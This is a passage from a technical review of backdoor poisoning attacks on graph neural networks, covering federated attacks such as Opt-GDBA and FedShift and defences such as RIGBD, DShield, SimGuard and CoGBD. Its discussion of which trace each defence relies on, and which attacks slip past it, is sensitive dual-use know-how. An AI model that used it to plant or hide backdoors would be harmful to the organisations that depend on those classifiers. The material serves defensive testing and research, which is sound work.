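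| Setting | Values tried | Effect on node classification | Effect on graph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1 to 5 of 5 | Mixed; ASR falls as the number grows on most datasets | ASR mostly rises with the number |
| Start of the attack | From the first round to halfway through | A later start lowers ASR | A later start lowers ASR |
| Data split | Similar or different data at each client | ASR is higher with similar data | Depends on the architecture |
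| Trigger size | 3–10 nodes, or 10–50% of an average graph | Little effect, as 3 nodes are usually enough | ASR rises with size |
| Trigger type | Random or learned | Learned triggers do better | Random triggers mostly do better |
| Trigger position | Random or central nodes | Central nodes do better | Depends on the architecture |
| Poisoning rate | 10–50% of a malicious client's data | Mixed; ASR rises on most datasets | ASR rises |
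| Shared nodes | 10–50% overlap | No consistent effect | Not applicable |

Both entries are "mixed" because the paper's main text and appendix differ. For node classification, for example, a higher poisoning rate slightly lowers the ASR in the main text but raises it on most datasets in the appendix, which covers more of them. Timing had the most consistent effect. Attacks that started later did worse but still worked from any starting point, so a client that joins halfway through training is still a threat.

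In *Bkd-FedGNN*, ASR can fall as more clients turn malicious. The attackers work independently and the reported ASR is an average over them, so adding attackers doesn't necessarily help the existing ones. When all 5 clients are malicious, there is no honest client left to attack, so results at that end of the range are a poor guide to a real federation.

Most usefully, the study reports attack success rates separately for malicious and honest clients. In the node-classification benchmark, most attacks exceeded 90% on the malicious client, but the paper's example for honest clients is 24.52%. In graph classification, the highest rate on the malicious client was 82.24%, and the example for honest clients is 61.86%.

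The rates on malicious and honest clients differ because each client's rate is computed with that client's own weights, as the formulas in the appendix show. If every client used the same averaged model on similar data, the two rates should be close. A malicious client that has just trained on its own poisoned data has a model with a strong backdoor, but no other client uses that model. The rate on honest clients measures harm, though it still needs comparing with the rate on an unpoisoned model.

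### Learning a position and shape for each trigger

Opt-GDBA (2024) trains a generator to choose the trigger's nodes and shape for each graph, instead of setting them at random. The trigger's position mattered a great deal in the 2021 Twitter experiment. During training, each malicious client uses the latest global model from the server to improve its generator, so the triggers adapt as the global model changes.

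With 40 clients, 8 of them malicious, Opt-GDBA's learned triggers reached a backdoor accuracy (the paper's term for ASR) of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Random triggers split among the same clients reached 0.40 to 0.63. Some of the random triggers' success may not be due to the backdoor, since a clean model would also put some of these graphs in the target class, but learning the triggers gives a large advantage either way.

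The backdoor also persisted when training continued on clean data. The toy model suggests why it might. Once the attacker stops, honest training removes the backdoor only as fast as it disturbs the weights involved, and if clean graphs never activate those weights it may hardly disturb them. Expelling a malicious client therefore doesn't repair the model. (The work that introduced Opt-GDBA also offers a certified defence, which splits each test graph into subgraphs and takes a majority vote.)

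Comparing Opt-GDBA with the 2022 experiments requires some care, because the word "centralised" has two meanings.

| | Centralised attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One malicious client uses the whole trigger | Several malicious clients each use a part |
| Opt-GDBA | All malicious clients share the same trigger | Each malicious client has its own trigger |

In the Opt-GDBA experiments, the distributed and centralised attacks use the same number of malicious clients and the same total number of trigger edges. If 8 clients have local triggers of 5 edges each, the centralised attack's shared trigger has 40. This removes much of the confounding in the 2022 comparison, where the distributed attack had more attackers and more poison. Both comparisons found that the distributed attack was stronger, but because their controls differ, one result does not replicate the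 other.

### The same attacks with fewer malicious clients

Opt-GDBA's figures come from tests with one malicious client in five. In *Hide and Find*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) retested it with smaller shares, along with the random split attack and GTA. They kept the number of malicious clients at 4 (2 on DD, the smallest dataset) and added honest clients to lower the malicious share from 20% to 10% and then 5%. The malicious clients poisoned 10% of their graphs, and training ran for 40 rounds with a GAT model.

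The table gives the ASR in per cent at shares of 20%, 10% and 5%, in that order. NCI109, Mutagenicity and FRANKENSTEIN contain molecules, and DD contains proteins. Eth-Phish&Hack contains transaction graphs of Ethereum accounts, some involved in phishing or hacking, and Gossipcop contains graphs of how news stories spread on Twitter.

| Dataset | Random split | GTA | Opt-GDBA | NI-GDBA | FedShift |
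|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 1, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 2 | 3, 5, 9 | 59, 65, 71 | 88, 86, 85 |
| NCI109 | 48, 16, 18 | 98, 37, 29 | 84, 35, 33 | 66, 59, 65 | 98, 96, 95 |
| Mutagenicity | 38, 7, 6 | 99, 73, 56 | 56, 9, 8 | 12, 29, 95 | 99, 97, 95 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 31, 20, 17 | 100, 79, 28 | 85, 33, 25 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 99 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 5, 4, 4 | 99, 78, 49 | 16, 5, 4 | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 99 |
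| Gossipcop | 79, 24, 14 | 100, 99, 83 | 94, 75, 36 | 100, 100, 100 | 99, 100, 100 |

The three ordinary backdoors all weaken as more honest clients join. Averaged over the six datasets, Opt-GDBA's success rate falls from 56% to 19% and GTA's from 84% to 41%. On the Ethereum data, the closest of the six to a fraud detection task, GTA still succeeds about half the time with one malicious client in 20, while Opt-GDBA rarely succeeds at any share of malicious clients tested.

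Dilution is only part of the reason, because the attackers also have fewer graphs to poison. If the clients have equal amounts of data, each of the 20 clients in the first Mutagenicity test trains on about 173 graphs, and the four attackers poison about 69 in total. With 80 clients, each has about 43 graphs, and the attackers poison only 17. The short training run also makes slow attacks less likely to succeed. In the toy model, where honest clients' updates don't counteract the backdoor, attackers with 5% of the weight in the average need 21 of the 40 rounds to make the backdoor work. *Bkd-FedGNN* trained its graph classifiers for 1,000 rounds by default.

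The original Opt-GDBA results may still be right despite the attack's low scores here, because the datasets, poisoning budget and training length can all affect an attack, and researchers have little incentive to tune the attacks they compare with their own. The ranking of attacks also varies between papers. GTA beats Opt-GDBA on all six datasets at the 20% share. In *Bkd-FedGNN*, however, GTA with randomly placed triggers reached only about 14% on a graph-classification task, while a random trigger placed with a cluster-based score reached 82%. Someone testing a graph classifier should include a random trigger, GTA and Opt-GDBA rather than rely on one paper's choice of the strongest attack.

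### Light poisoning and a search at test time

The last two columns of the table cover attacks that happen partly or entirely after training. In NI-GDBA, the malicious clients take part in training without poisoning it, keep a copy of the finished global model and use it to find changes to a graph that push it into the target class. In this report's terms, it is an evasion attack by an insider who has the model's weights.

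FedShift, the attack introduced in *Hide and Find*, adds light poisoning beforehand. Each malicious client trains a local model and a small generator, which alters the features of a few nodes without touching any edges. The generator minimises

$$L_1 = \lambda_d\left(1 - \cos(v_p, c)\right) + \lambda_h L_{\text{homo}} + \lambda_c\, \ell\left(f(G_p), y_s\right)$$

Here $G_p$ is the altered graph, $v_p$ is the local model's representation of it, and $c$ is the nearest of three cluster centres found among graphs of the target class. The first term moves the altered graph towards the target class. $L_{\text{homo}}$ keeps linked nodes similar, as in UGBA, and the last term helps keep the local model $f$'s prediction at the graph's true label $y_s$. The three $\lambda$ values weight the terms. The altered graph ends up near the boundary of the target class but still on the side of its true class,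 and the client trains on it without changing the label.

After federated training, the attacker freezes the global model $f^*$ and continues to train the same generator with a new objective:

$$L_2 = \ell\left(f^*(G_p), y_t\right) + \lambda_h L_{\text{homo}}$$

where $y_t$ is the target class. At test time, the attacker combines the changes found by the different clients. FedShift keeps an ASR of at least 85% on every dataset and at every share in the table. It also needs over 90% fewer training epochs than NI-GDBA to reach the same ASR, because its generator doesn't start from scratch.

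It is doubtful how much of this is a backdoor. The second objective is an ordinary evasion objective, and the paper calls FedShift an adversarial attack. NI-GDBA poisons nothing, yet its final ASR is within a point of FedShift's on FRANKENSTEIN, Eth-Phish&Hack and Gossipcop. On these datasets, half of those tested, the poison therefore adds nothing measurable to the final ASR.

FedShift does better on the other three, but its head start could come from the trained generator instead of the poison. This is more plausible because the altered graphs keep their true labels, so ordinary training should teach the model to resist the alteration, which is the opposite of what a dirty-label backdoor does. The attack also differs from the usual clean-label attack, since its poisoned graphs come from outside the target class. One could settle this by training the generator as before, leaving its output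 out of the training data, and then running the search. *Hide and Find* compares FedShift with and without the search, but its main comparisons don't include a version with only the poisoning removed.

The comparison it does make also suggests evasion. Using only the first stage gives an ASR of 41% on DD and 51% on FRANKENSTEIN, and adding the search raises these to 73% and 99%. On Gossipcop, the first stage alone reaches 98%, but without the control it's impossible to tell whether this is due to the training data or the generator.

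Some of the numbers also need checking. The complete attack scores 69% on NCI109 in this comparison but 95–98% in the main tests, although it poisons 10% of the graphs and alters 10% of the feature dimensions in both. NI-GDBA's jump on Mutagenicity from 29% to 95% is suspicious too, because its ASR and clean accuracy at the 5% share are identical to FedShift's, and its clean accuracy is 11 points above that of the other three attacks. One set of results may have been copied into the wrong column.

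The models are weak on some of the datasets. Always choosing the larger class would be right for about 59% of the DD graphs and 55% of the FRANKENSTEIN graphs, while the attacked models reach accuracies of only 61–68% and 58–61%. A classifier that has learned so little may be easy to manipulate, so an ASR of 100% against it is little evidence that the attack would work on a model good enough to deploy.

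FedShift still belongs in a federated test, because every client normally receives the finished model and can search it. If NI-GDBA succeeds against a model trained entirely by honest clients, protecting training from malicious clients won't help, and the model needs protection against evasion. If only FedShift succeeds, the tester should run the missing control before treating the result as evidence of poisoning.

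### Settings a federated test has to fix

Testers should measure ASR on the averaged model that honest clients will use, with those clients' own graphs. They should exclude graphs already in the target class, as Xu and colleagues do. They should measure ASR in the last round and again after several rounds without the attacker, since a backdoor that fades quickly needs a different response from one that stays.

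Testers should report both the number of malicious clients and their share of all clients. A share of 20% means one organisation in a group of 5 but 8 colluding organisations in a group of 40, which is a far stronger assumption. Swift's trials involved 13 banks, so one malicious bank would contribute 7.7% of an average that weights all banks equally. That falls between the two lower shares in the *Hide and Find* table. At those two shares, the random split attack, GTA and Opt-GDBA did much worse on average than at 20%. A consortium of 13 should start by testing with one malicious member and treat two or three as the severe case.

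Many federated systems weight each client by the amount of data it has instead of averaging all clients equally, so a bank with 40% of the transactions would have 40% of the influence. If clients report their own totals, a malicious one could exaggerate its total to gain influence. A tester should use the production system's weighting and try the attack from the largest client as well as a typical one.

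Large federations often sample only a few clients in each round. If 4 of 40 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, 30% of rounds include no malicious client. When a round includes exactly one, that client contributes a tenth of the average, four times its share under full participation. The attackers' average influence is the same as with full participation, but it is concentrated in some rounds, and honest training can weaken the backdoor in the rounds without them. All four malicious clients appear together in only about 0.2% of rounds, so a trigger split among them has to work when its parts arrive in different rounds.

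Testers also have to state whether the malicious clients stay the same throughout. *FedLSG* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated GNNs, assumes that the attacker can change which clients it compromises from round to round. This assumption fits an intruder who moves between phones or small branch servers better than it fits a bank with one dishonest employee. Changing the compromised clients also makes the attack harder to handle for any defence that builds up a record of each client's behaviour.

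Dividing a public dataset at random gives every client a similar mix of data, which few real groups have. One bank may serve mostly small businesses and another mostly students. Uneven splits raised the ASR for some architectures in *Bkd-FedGNN* and lowered it for others, so a tester can't assume that a random split is the cautious choice. The best split copies the differences between the actual members, including differences in size. For node classifiers, the tester also has to decide how many nodes appear in more than one client's graph.

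Some collaborations divide the data by column instead of by row. For example, a bank and a phone company might hold different features of the same customers, with only the bank holding the labels. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (2025) finds that an attacker can plant a backdoor in this arrangement even without access to the labels. The averaging calculations above don't apply to this arrangement, so it needs a separate test.

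Finally, testers should control how many graphs each malicious client poisons and report the total. If all clients hold the same number of graphs, the poisoned share of the training data is the fraction of clients that are malicious multiplied by the fraction of graphs each of them poisons. For example, if four of 20 clients are malicious and each poisons 10% of its graphs, 2% of the training data is poisoned. If four of 80 are malicious, the share falls to 0.5%. When testers add honest clients to study dilution, they should keep the number of clean and poisoned graphs at each malicious client the same. To compare one attacker with several, they should instead keep the total number of poisoned graphs the same, for example by splitting one client's 60 poisoned graphs evenly among three clients.

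## Finding poisoned data and training around it

An organisation that trains a model on its own servers can inspect every example and retrain as often as it likes, which no single member of a federation can do. At least seven published defences use this access to find poisoned nodes and train a model that ignores their triggers. Similarity pruning and outlier detection use only the nodes' features and edges. Several of the newer defences also train a first model on the suspect data, which may itself contain a backdoor, and use its behaviour as evidence of poisoning.

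Most of these defenses depend on one trace that poisoning tends to leave. An attack that doesn't leave it has a good chance of getting past the defense, so a defender needs to know which trace a defense relies on as well as its main reported result.

### Predictions that depend on a single edge

In the toy example with one averaging layer, attaching a trigger node to a node with three neighbours raised that node's average from 0.20 to 0.36 and changed its class from A to B. Deleting the trigger's edge returns the average to 0.20 and the class to A. Deleting the edge to any one ordinary neighbour instead leaves the node in class B, with an average between 0.375 and 0.425.

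*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RIGBD, a defence based on this effect. The same group had earlier designed DPGBA, an attack that no published defence could stop at the time. The more obvious test, deleting each edge in turn, took 43 seconds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of RIGBD. Deleting edges one at a time also fails when two edges connect the trigger to its node, because either edge alone keeps the trigger working.

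RIGBD instead deletes a random half of all edges, records the new predictions, and repeats this 20 times. Each node gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\left(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_i^k\right)$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the list of class probabilities for node $i$ with all edges present and $\mathbf{p}_i^k$ is the list in round $k$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ. The scoring model ignores each node's own features. Otherwise, deleting neighbours would give those features more weight, and the predictions for clean nodes would move too.

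A trigger with one edge loses it in about 10 of the 20 rounds, and a trigger with two edges loses both in about 5. A trigger with five edges loses all of them in only one round in 32 on average, so there is a 53% chance that this never happens in 20 rounds. Losing some of the edges may weaken the trigger enough to raise the score anyway, but the published tests stop at two edges, so triggers with more edges need testing.

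The paper also has a theorem meant to guarantee that clean nodes' representations hardly change, but it has the same weakness as the bound for BA-Logic. Dropping half the edges leaves an average Cora node with two neighbours, and the upper bound on the probability of even the largest possible change is then about 1,050. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, and the evidence for RIGBD comes from its experiments.

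RIGBD turns scores into a list of suspects by taking the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class, then moving down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels. Every node above that point is a suspect. On a clean graph, the top nodes have mixed labels, so the list ends almost immediately, and RIGBD lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. The rule suits attacks with one target class. If an attack has four equally common target classes, the labels of the second and third nodes both differ from the first node's label in 9 cases out of 16, and the list then contains only one node.

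### Training against the suspects instead of deleting them

RIGBD keeps the suspects in the training data and trains a second model $f$ with the loss

$$\min_f \; \sum_{v_i \in V_S} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} \; + \sum_{v_j \in V_L \setminus V_S} \ell\left(f(v_j), y_j\right)$$

The first sum lowers the probability that the model assigns to the target class $y_t$ for each node in the set of suspects $V_S$, so the model learns to discount the trigger. The second sum is ordinary training on the labelled nodes $V_L$ outside $V_S$.

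Deleting suspected nodes is simpler than training against them, but it doesn't stop triggers that work without any poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from the training data, the clean model still put 35% of triggered Cora nodes in the target class, compared with 14% for random guessing over seven classes. Deletion also leaves behind any poisoned nodes that the search misses. With deliberately weak settings on OGB-arxiv, RIGBD found only 17% of the poisoned nodes. Deleting those nodes left an attack success rate of about 80%, while training against them reduced it to 1.9%.

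The main tests ran three attacks, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, on six datasets. Without a defence the attacks had ASRs of 75% to 100%, and with RIGBD none exceeded 0.4%. Clean accuracy was at most 1.1 points below that of the undefended model. RIGBD found between 70% and 100% of the poisoned nodes, and at least 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. It also worked on Cora with only ten poisoned nodes. On three small graphs in which neighbours often belong to different classes, the ASR fell from 93–100% to at most 3.7%, though the scores of clean and poisoned nodes were closer together.

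SPEAR violates the assumption because it has no trigger edge to delete, and other groups later tested it and found that it mostly survives RIGBD. A clean-label attack could violate the assumption too, because the poisoned node truly belongs to the target class and its prediction may well stay the same without the trigger. In both cases the scores resemble those of a clean graph and the list of suspects is short, so a short list is no evidence that the data are clean.

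A wrong list of suspects causes a more visible failure. The first term of the loss has no lower limit, so if the suspects are clean members of a class, training keeps pushing the model away from that class. Accuracy then falls in that class while the others hardly change, which a defender can see only by checking each class separately.

### Labels that disagree with a model trained without them

Detecting clean-label attacks requires a different trace from detecting dirty-label ones, and *DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looks for both. In a dirty-label attack, the false label pulls a poisoned node towards the target class during training, although its features and neighbours still resemble those of another class. In a clean-label attack that alters features, the backdoored model relies heavily on the same few altered features in every poisoned node.

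To find the first trace, DShield trains one model in the ordinary way and another without labels, so false labels can't directly influence the second. For the label-free model, it makes two altered copies of the graph, each with some edges deleted and some features blanked out. It then trains a network to give each node similar representations in both copies and to reconstruct the node's features.

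DShield then compares distances between nodes that share a label $y$:

$$D_s^y = \max\left(D_{\text{ssl}}^y - D_{\text{sl}}^y,\; 0\right)$$

$D_{\text{sl}}^y$ contains the distances between every pair of these nodes in the ordinary model, and $D_{\text{ssl}}^y$ contains the distances in the label-free one. Subtracting the first from the second gives a high value for pairs that only the labels brought together. If a relabelled node and an honest one are 9 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, their value is 7. Two honest nodes that are 3 apart without labels and 2 apart with them have a value of 1.

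For the second trace, DShield uses gradients to find the features that helped each node's prediction, compresses them into a few dimensions, and computes a second set of distances. It combines the two sets and clusters the nodes of each class. It treats the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the class, as clean, and the nodes outside it as candidates for poisoned nodes. It then decides which classes are targets, and the final training penalises good performance on the candidates from those classes.

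The tests used 21 attacks: twelve published attacks on node classifiers, five mixed or defence-aware attacks, and four on graph classifiers. The table shows a selection, including the main weak results. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, UGBA | 97.5 | 1.3 | 83.0 | 82.2 |
| Cora, DPGBA | 96.2 | 2.7 | 84.6 | 78.3 |
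| Cora, GCBA (clean-label) | 81.7 | 1.1 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| Pubmed, PerCBA (clean-label) | 100.0 | 8.1 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Pubmed, fixed subgraph | 62.8 | 35.9 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Pubmed, TRAP | 48.3 | 45.8 | 85.2 | 82.2 |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 99.4 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| OGB-arxiv, GB-FGSM | 82.9 | 35.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |

Similarity pruning, the next-best defence in the comparison, left an ASR of 54.5% against UGBA on Cora. The two weak results on Pubmed may not be failures. In the tests of mixed and defence-aware attacks, Yu and colleagues also ran triggers on models trained without poison, and for four of the five attacks on Pubmed, these models still put 38% to 40% of the triggered nodes in the target class. The same effect could account for the fixed subgraph's ASR of 36%. The GB-FGSM result on OGB-arxiv is harder to explain this way, since unpoisoned models there had ASRs of about 5% or less.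 But GB-FGSM's triggers are adversarial examples designed to work across models, so some of its success may also be evasion.

One of the defence-aware attacks trained its own label-free model and used it to make the poisoned nodes resemble the target class. DShield reduced the attack's success rate on Cora from 85% to 4%, but clean accuracy fell by seven percentage points. The attacker can't copy the defender's label-free model exactly, because that model depends on the finished poisoned graph.

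The graph-classification results look just as good, with ASRs falling from 97–100% to below 5%, but most of the undefended models were inaccurate. They scored only 23% to 33% on ENZYMES and 36% to 38% on MNIST, which is an easy task for a good model. The results are therefore weak evidence that the defense would protect a model accurate enough to deploy.

#### Where DShield's steps can fail

DShield's step for identifying target classes can't single out one class in two-class tasks such as fraud detection. It gives each class a score for how far its candidates lie from its clean nodes. It then divides each score's distance from the median score by the median of those distances, and flags classes with a high result. With two classes, both scores are equally far from their median, so the result is always 1 for both, and any threshold flags both classes or neither. Treating both as possible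 targets would avoid this, and the graph version did work on PROTEINS, which has two classes.

DShield's second weak point is that it needs most of the examples in each class to be clean. If only 30 clean accounts are labeled "fake" and an attacker adds 31 poisoned ones with that label, DShield would keep the poisoned accounts and treat the clean ones as suspect. Common classes are much safer because the attacker would have to add many more poisoned examples to outnumber the clean ones.

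BA-Logic may also leave too little of either trace for DShield to detect. Both clean-label attacks in the tests change the poisoned node's own features, while BA-Logic attaches new nodes and leaves those features unchanged. Its labels are correct, so they should disagree less with the label-free model. The attached nodes could still shift the representations enough for DShield to detect them, but only a test would show whether they do. If DShield misses an attack, the class scores it computes will probably all be similar, as they would be for clean data.

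DShield is much slower than a filter. It took about a minute on Cora and 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, where pruning took under 4 seconds. A faster library for the compression and clustering steps cut the OGB-arxiv time to 3 minutes.

### Losses that fall early in training

A trigger is usually easier to learn than the ordinary differences between classes, so the loss on poisoned examples may fall first. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defence for image classifiers, separates out the examples that the model learns unusually fast and then trains the model to forget them.

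ABL has given uneven results on graphs. In the RIGBD experiments, it reduced UGBA's ASR on Cora from 99% to 15% but left DPGBA's at 87%. In the DShield experiments, it left UGBA's at 97%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the assumption transfers poorly from images to graphs because edges connect the nodes. Message passing mixes a poisoned node's representation with those of its clean neighbours, which could reduce the difference in how fast the model learns them. The defender must also choose in advance what share of the data to separate, without knowing how much is poisoned.

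LoSplit, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, was designed for graphs. *A2GBD* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a defence that separates out poisoned nodes by how losses drift early in training. Using loss has an advantage over deleting edges because it doesn't depend on where the trigger is. A model can learn a trigger in a node's own features just as quickly as an attached subgraph.

Correct labels are the obvious way to break the assumption, because a clean-label example's ordinary features already fit its label and the model also learns typical unpoisoned examples of the class quickly. A trigger that is very hard to learn could also fail to stand out, though it would probably make a weaker backdoor. In either case, the losses wouldn't form two groups, or the group learned quickly would contain easy nodes from every class in roughly their normal proportions.

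Anyone training a GNN on untrusted labels can save each labelled node's loss after each of the first few dozen passes and compare the nodes whose loss falls fastest with the rest, even without adopting LoSplit. This check takes little extra computation, since training already computes the losses.

### Trigger nodes that are too alike

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all train a generator to suit each trigger to its node, but in practice the triggers vary much less than this suggests. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, measured the similarity between trigger nodes on Cora and found that nearly all of those from GTA and DPGBA shared a single set of features. UGBA's varied more but were still much more alike than real nodes. The trigger nodes that an attack connected directly to its victims also all had the same, or nearly the same, number of neighbours.

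Their defence, SimGuard, first clusters the nodes by their features and keeps only clusters whose members have almost exactly the same number of neighbours. This second condition matters on OGB-arxiv, where many real nodes have similar features. It would miss UGBA's triggers on Cora, whose number of neighbours varies a little, so SimGuard also computes

$$G_v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \frac{\sum_j |x_{vj} - x_{rj}|}{\sum_j \left(|x_{vj}| + |x_{rj}|\right)}$$

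for each node $v$. Here $x_{vj}$ is the value of the node's feature $j$, and $R$ is a set of nodes that are very probably clean. SimGuard sorts the nodes by this score, finds the largest gap between consecutive scores, and treats everything above the gap as a trigger. An autoencoder chooses the clean nodes, after SimGuard has set aside the suspicious clusters so that many identical triggers can't pass as normal.

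Finally, SimGuard trains a small detector to separate the triggers it found from clean nodes. The detector can remove triggers from new inputs as well as from the training data. RIGBD can't do this, since it only trains the model not to predict the target class when a trigger is present.

This difference led Liu and colleagues to propose another measure, the defence recovery rate, which is the share of attacked nodes that get back the prediction they had before the attack. An ASR of 0% doesn't imply a high recovery rate. A triggered paper on neural networks may no longer land in the attacker's class, theory, and still end up in genetic algorithms. They argue that training against suspects returns a node to its earlier class only by luck, so the expected recovery rate is

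$$\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of attacked nodes that the model already put in the target class. With seven equally common classes this is 14%. A version of RIGBD that knew exactly which nodes were poisoned recovered 16% on Cora under GTA and UGBA, close to the formula, but its results on other datasets were often far higher. The formula assumes that the trigger completely swamps a node's own features, which is evidently not always so.

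SimGuard's recovery rate was at least 95% against four attacks (the fixed subgraph, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on six datasets. The ASR was below 10% in 23 of the 24 combinations. On Cora, it was 5.78% for three of the attacks, and clean accuracy was 84.44% for all four. These identical results would make sense if SimGuard removed every trigger and left the same clean graph each time. The remaining 5.78% would then be ordinary classification errors.

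The exception is DPGBA on Flickr, where the ASR was 87% before the defence and 86% after it, even though SimGuard found every trigger in the training data and the recovery rate was 99.8%. These results are consistent only if the clean model already put about 86% of those nodes in the target class, which would mean the attack had almost no effect.

SPEAR has no trigger nodes, so SimGuard has nothing to cluster. An attacker could also keep the trigger nodes but make them more varied, and SimGuard would find no dense cluster and no clear gap in the scores. EUMC, for instance, draws on dozens of real subgraphs for each class, which should make its triggers less alike than those from a generator.

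SimGuard can also flag legitimate nodes by mistake. New accounts on a social platform, for example, may all have a default profile and one connection, which is the pattern SimGuard treats as a trigger. A defender should look at a sample of each flagged cluster before deleting it, and perhaps exclude accounts younger than a few days. The clustering may be slow on large graphs, because in the worst case it compares every pair of nodes. That is about nine billion pairs for the training part of OGB-arxiv, although a sparse approximation needs far fewer.

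### Features that don't fit the neighbourhood

A trigger in a node's own features leaves the edges intact, but it can still make the node unlike its neighbours. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measures this as

$$H(v) = \text{sim}\left(\mathbf{x}_v,\; \text{AGGR}\{\mathbf{x}_u : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

which is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. Similarity pruning, by contrast, compares a node with one neighbour at a time.

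The table shows the average values for clean nodes and for the nodes that two of the attacks poisoned.

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Poisoned by UGBA | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Poisoned by SPEAR | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

SPEAR is easy to find on OGB-arxiv because the averages are so far apart. On Flickr they differ by only 0.01, so the values of individual nodes must overlap almost completely.

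The defence, CoGBD, therefore doesn't use this average directly. Its first stage trains a network to reconstruct features within each node's neighbourhood in three directions, and marks nodes with large errors as candidates. The second stage trains the final model to be less confident about the candidates. Each candidate's weight in this training depends on its reconstruction error, which limits the damage when a candidate turns out to be clean. CoGBD stopped SPEAR in the 2026 rerun, where both filters and RIGBD failed.

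The paper states as a theorem that any effective backdoor attack makes poisoned nodes fit their neighbourhoods less well on average. This seems unlikely to hold for every attack. The argument starts from the fact that a trigger has to move a node's representation towards the target class. But if the node's neighbours already belong to that class, a feature trigger that moves the node towards it could make the node fit better. Such nodes exist at the border between any two classes, and poisoning them would be a good test of CoGBD.

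Fraud data could produce many false alarms. A fraudulent account that trades mostly with honest customers differs from its neighbours even without poisoning, so CoGBD could flag the examples most needed to train a fraud detector. If a large part of the "fraud" class appears among the candidates, the defence has probably flagged real fraud instead of triggers.

### Large triggers or influential ones

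PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, relies on the fact that message passing dilutes a trigger node's influence among the target's other neighbours. In the toy example, attacking a node with 19 neighbours took three attached nodes without the backdoor and only one with it, but that one node adds 15 times as much to the score as an average neighbour. An attacker therefore needs either several trigger nodes or a few with unusual influence.

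The defence checks for two signs of a trigger. Several linked trigger nodes tend to be predictable from one another, while a single strong trigger node has an outsized effect on the nodes around it. An attacker who reduces one sign makes the other harder to avoid, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. The defence was tested against nine attacks on four datasets, and it also worked against multi-target versions of UGBA and DPGBA.

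This argument is weak for low-degree nodes. A node with three neighbours changes class when one fairly ordinary node joins them, so the attack doesn't need to be large or have much influence. The argument is also weak for feature triggers, because a change to the victim's own features doesn't have to pass through a neighbour. False alarms are most likely at legitimate hubs, such as a payroll account that pays thousands of people, so a defender should check whether the most suspicious nodes are just the best-connected ones.

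### Choosing a repair for each node

These defences all use a response fixed in advance. A2GBD, by Du and colleagues, instead trains an agent by reinforcement learning to choose a repair for each suspicious node, step by step. It first ranks nodes by two scores. One combines the uncertainty of the prediction with how unusual the node's number of neighbours and local density are. The other measures how stable the node's representation is when the defence samples different neighbours. The agent receives the 50 highest-ranked nodes, or 125 on OGB-arxiv.

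The agent has three possible actions. It can cut edges between nodes that differ in their representations or in their number of neighbours. It can smooth a node's features towards those of its neighbours:

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \alpha\,\mathbf{x}_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{|N(v_i)|}\sum_{v_j \in N(v_i)} \mathbf{x}_j$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a trigger value of 1 among neighbours with 0 falls to 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two, so this action suits attacks like SPEAR. The third action makes a prediction less confident by flattening its class probabilities but keeps their order, so on its own it can't change the predicted class or lower the ASR. The agent's reward rises when the ASR falls or clean accuracy improves, and each change the agent makes lowers it.

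On four datasets, A2GBD reduced the ASRs of GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR from 75–100% to at most 0.7% and lowered clean accuracy by up to three points. These would be the best results of any single defence against both kinds of trigger, but there are several reasons for caution.

- The comparison with other defences is uneven. A2GBD faced a training graph that mixed UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR. On CiteSeer, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, all 72 figures for the undefended model, pruning, outlier detection and RIGBD under the three older attacks are identical to those in the 2024 RIGBD paper, which used one attack per graph.

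- The detection figures don't fit the settings. A list of 125 nodes can hold at most 22% of the 565 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, yet the paper reports finding 85% to 91%. The list would have to change many times during the defence.

- The stability score is high for clean nodes and low for suspicious ones, but the ranking adds it to the first score. The weight that A2GBD learns for it would have to be negative, or the ranking would favour clean nodes.

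- The paper says the defence needs no clean graph, but its method begins by training a model on one. The reward also needs an estimate of the ASR, which is hard to get without some idea of the trigger.

Du and colleagues also report that A2GBD takes about a third of RIGBD's time against four attacks, but this assumes one RIGBD run per attack. A defender has one training graph and would run RIGBD once, whatever the graph contains, so A2GBD would save no time. Training it took slightly longer than training RIGBD for a single attack.

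Attacks that poison many more nodes than the list can hold, or that leave representations stable when neighbours change, would be good tests of A2GBD. If the agent's reward stops improving while it mostly repairs nodes with correct labels, the ranking has probably missed the poisoned nodes. Without a trusted clean graph, the ranking model may also contain the backdoor.

### Which defence to run first

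The choice depends mainly on who sets the labels, whether attackers can edit their own features, and how much trusted data exists.

| Situation | First choice | Computing time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
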